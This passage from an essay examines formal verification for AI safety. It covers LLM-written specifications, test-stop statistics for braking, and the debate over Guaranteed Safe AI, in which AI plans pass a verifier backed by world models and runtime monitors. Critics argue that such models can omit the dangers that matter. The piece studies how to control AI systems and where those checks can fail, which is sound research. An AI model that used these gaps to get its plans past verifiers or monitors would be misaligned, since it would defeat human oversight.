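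Some kinds of error are disappearing. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), which concerns ordinary programs, reports syntax errors in 27 per cent of GPT-4's attempts and 1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's. *PAT-Agent* (2025) describes a system that uses failed checks to repair its models, and the system produced a model that passed verification for each of its 40 test descriptions. However, the model with the jumping obstacle also passed verification, so a pass does not show that a model is realistic.

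Modelling from existing code has received less attention. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose with 400 Python programs, all from general programming tests.

### Showing that the model fits

An AI system could prove that a following distance of 78 metres is enough on a dry road and that 108 metres is enough on a wet one. Somebody still has to brake the car and measure to find out which distance applies on a particular road.

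Kabra and colleagues see an advantage in this over pure mathematics, because engineers can compare a physical model's predictions with measurements from test runs. AI can help by proposing models, fitting their constants and choosing informative tests. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one stop in 1,000 falls short of a deceleration of 4 m/s², a manufacturer needs about 3,000 test stops on randomly chosen roads and days, all of which reach that figure. At 50 stops a day, the tests take two months, however quickly an AI system finds the proof.

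The forest department has the same problem, because its strategy requires exact counts. If it adds one predator too many, the populations rise and fall in cycles, and each regularly drops below its balance point. The theorem is still true, but the department fails if the minimums equal the balance points.

A model learned from data still needs to be checked. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a learned world model is safe, because errors in observation, planning or control can also lead to unsafe decisions.

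### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about whether proofs could also make much more powerful AI systems safe to use in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification, and a verifier. The AI system submits its plans, and only those that pass the verifier are carried out. The paper grades world models by how well founded they are. Level 0 means having no world model, level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and level 4 requires formally verified abstractions of the laws of physics.

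Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can make such models accurate enough for the most serious threats. He points out that engineers formally verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself. He also cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk. Despite heavy investment in self-driving cars, none comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

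He thinks biology is even harder to model. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, a model would have to simulate a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

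Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a model can be sound without being precise. It could reject every viral sequence encoding a protein that might get the virus into a human cell, without predicting how often a patient will cough. This would also block some useful gene therapies, much as the kerb model stops the car for people who are standing still. Agustín Martinez Suñe adds that the specification can limit the probability of harm, so the proposal doesn't require a failure rate of zero. Ammann would also use runtime monitors and backup controllers, and verify plans only over short periods.

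This is a good answer to the demand for precision. But the virus check is sound only if entering a cell in this way is the only route to harm, and Dickson mentions that someone could also insert the sequence into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Even if every assumption in Ammann's model is cautious, the model could still omit the danger that matters, just as a traffic model could omit floods.

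In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and says that runtime monitoring would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. The evidence from vehicles doesn't fully support either objection. The following-distance rule is a sound over-approximation, and cars can keep the gaps it requires. Worst-case predictions passed more than 98 per cent of the checks in the Munich recordings. The rule and the predictions both depend on assumptions about braking or other people's behaviour, which is a good reason to monitor them.

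Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, wants engineers to design systems that can be verified, instead of trying to verify existing ones. For DNA synthesis, he suggests that a safety board list approved sequences. The proof then has to show only that the synthesis machine can't make anything else, and the board remains responsible for deciding what is safe. Similarly, a fenced lane for driverless vehicles would remove most pedestrians from the model.

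Omohundro also argues, in a comment on Dickson's essay, that known physics already covers everything in ordinary life. Another commenter objects that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental laws, and instead use approximations that suit one application and fit them to measurements. The commenter adds that nobody could predict in detail how water freezes under pressure from quantum field theory alone. A simpler objection for cars is that nobody can work out where the ice is from the laws of physics alone, even if those laws are complete.

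Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, holds that the limits are theoretical as well as practical. He has proved that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. This obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because software routinely solves large NP-complete problems in chip design.

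Ammann doesn't recommend the proposal for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do, and considers it better suited to electrical grids and supply chains. Yet she lists autonomous vehicles among its current or near-future applications. That is plausible on a motorway without pedestrians, but in a city the car's safety can depend on whether one person steps off the kerb.

Both defenders expect AI to do much of the work. In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the experts were right. Ammann acknowledges that the approach also requires a much greater ability to produce models and specifications. The traffic-law studies suggest that this ability has advanced less than theorem proving.

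The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach, including tools for writing world models and specifications. In early 2025, a defender of the approach commented under Ammann's reply that ARIA and others were funding many projects that should serve as tests, but conceded there were no compelling demonstrations yet. Hatfield-Dodds, who had called the approach "vaporware", wrote that he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet.
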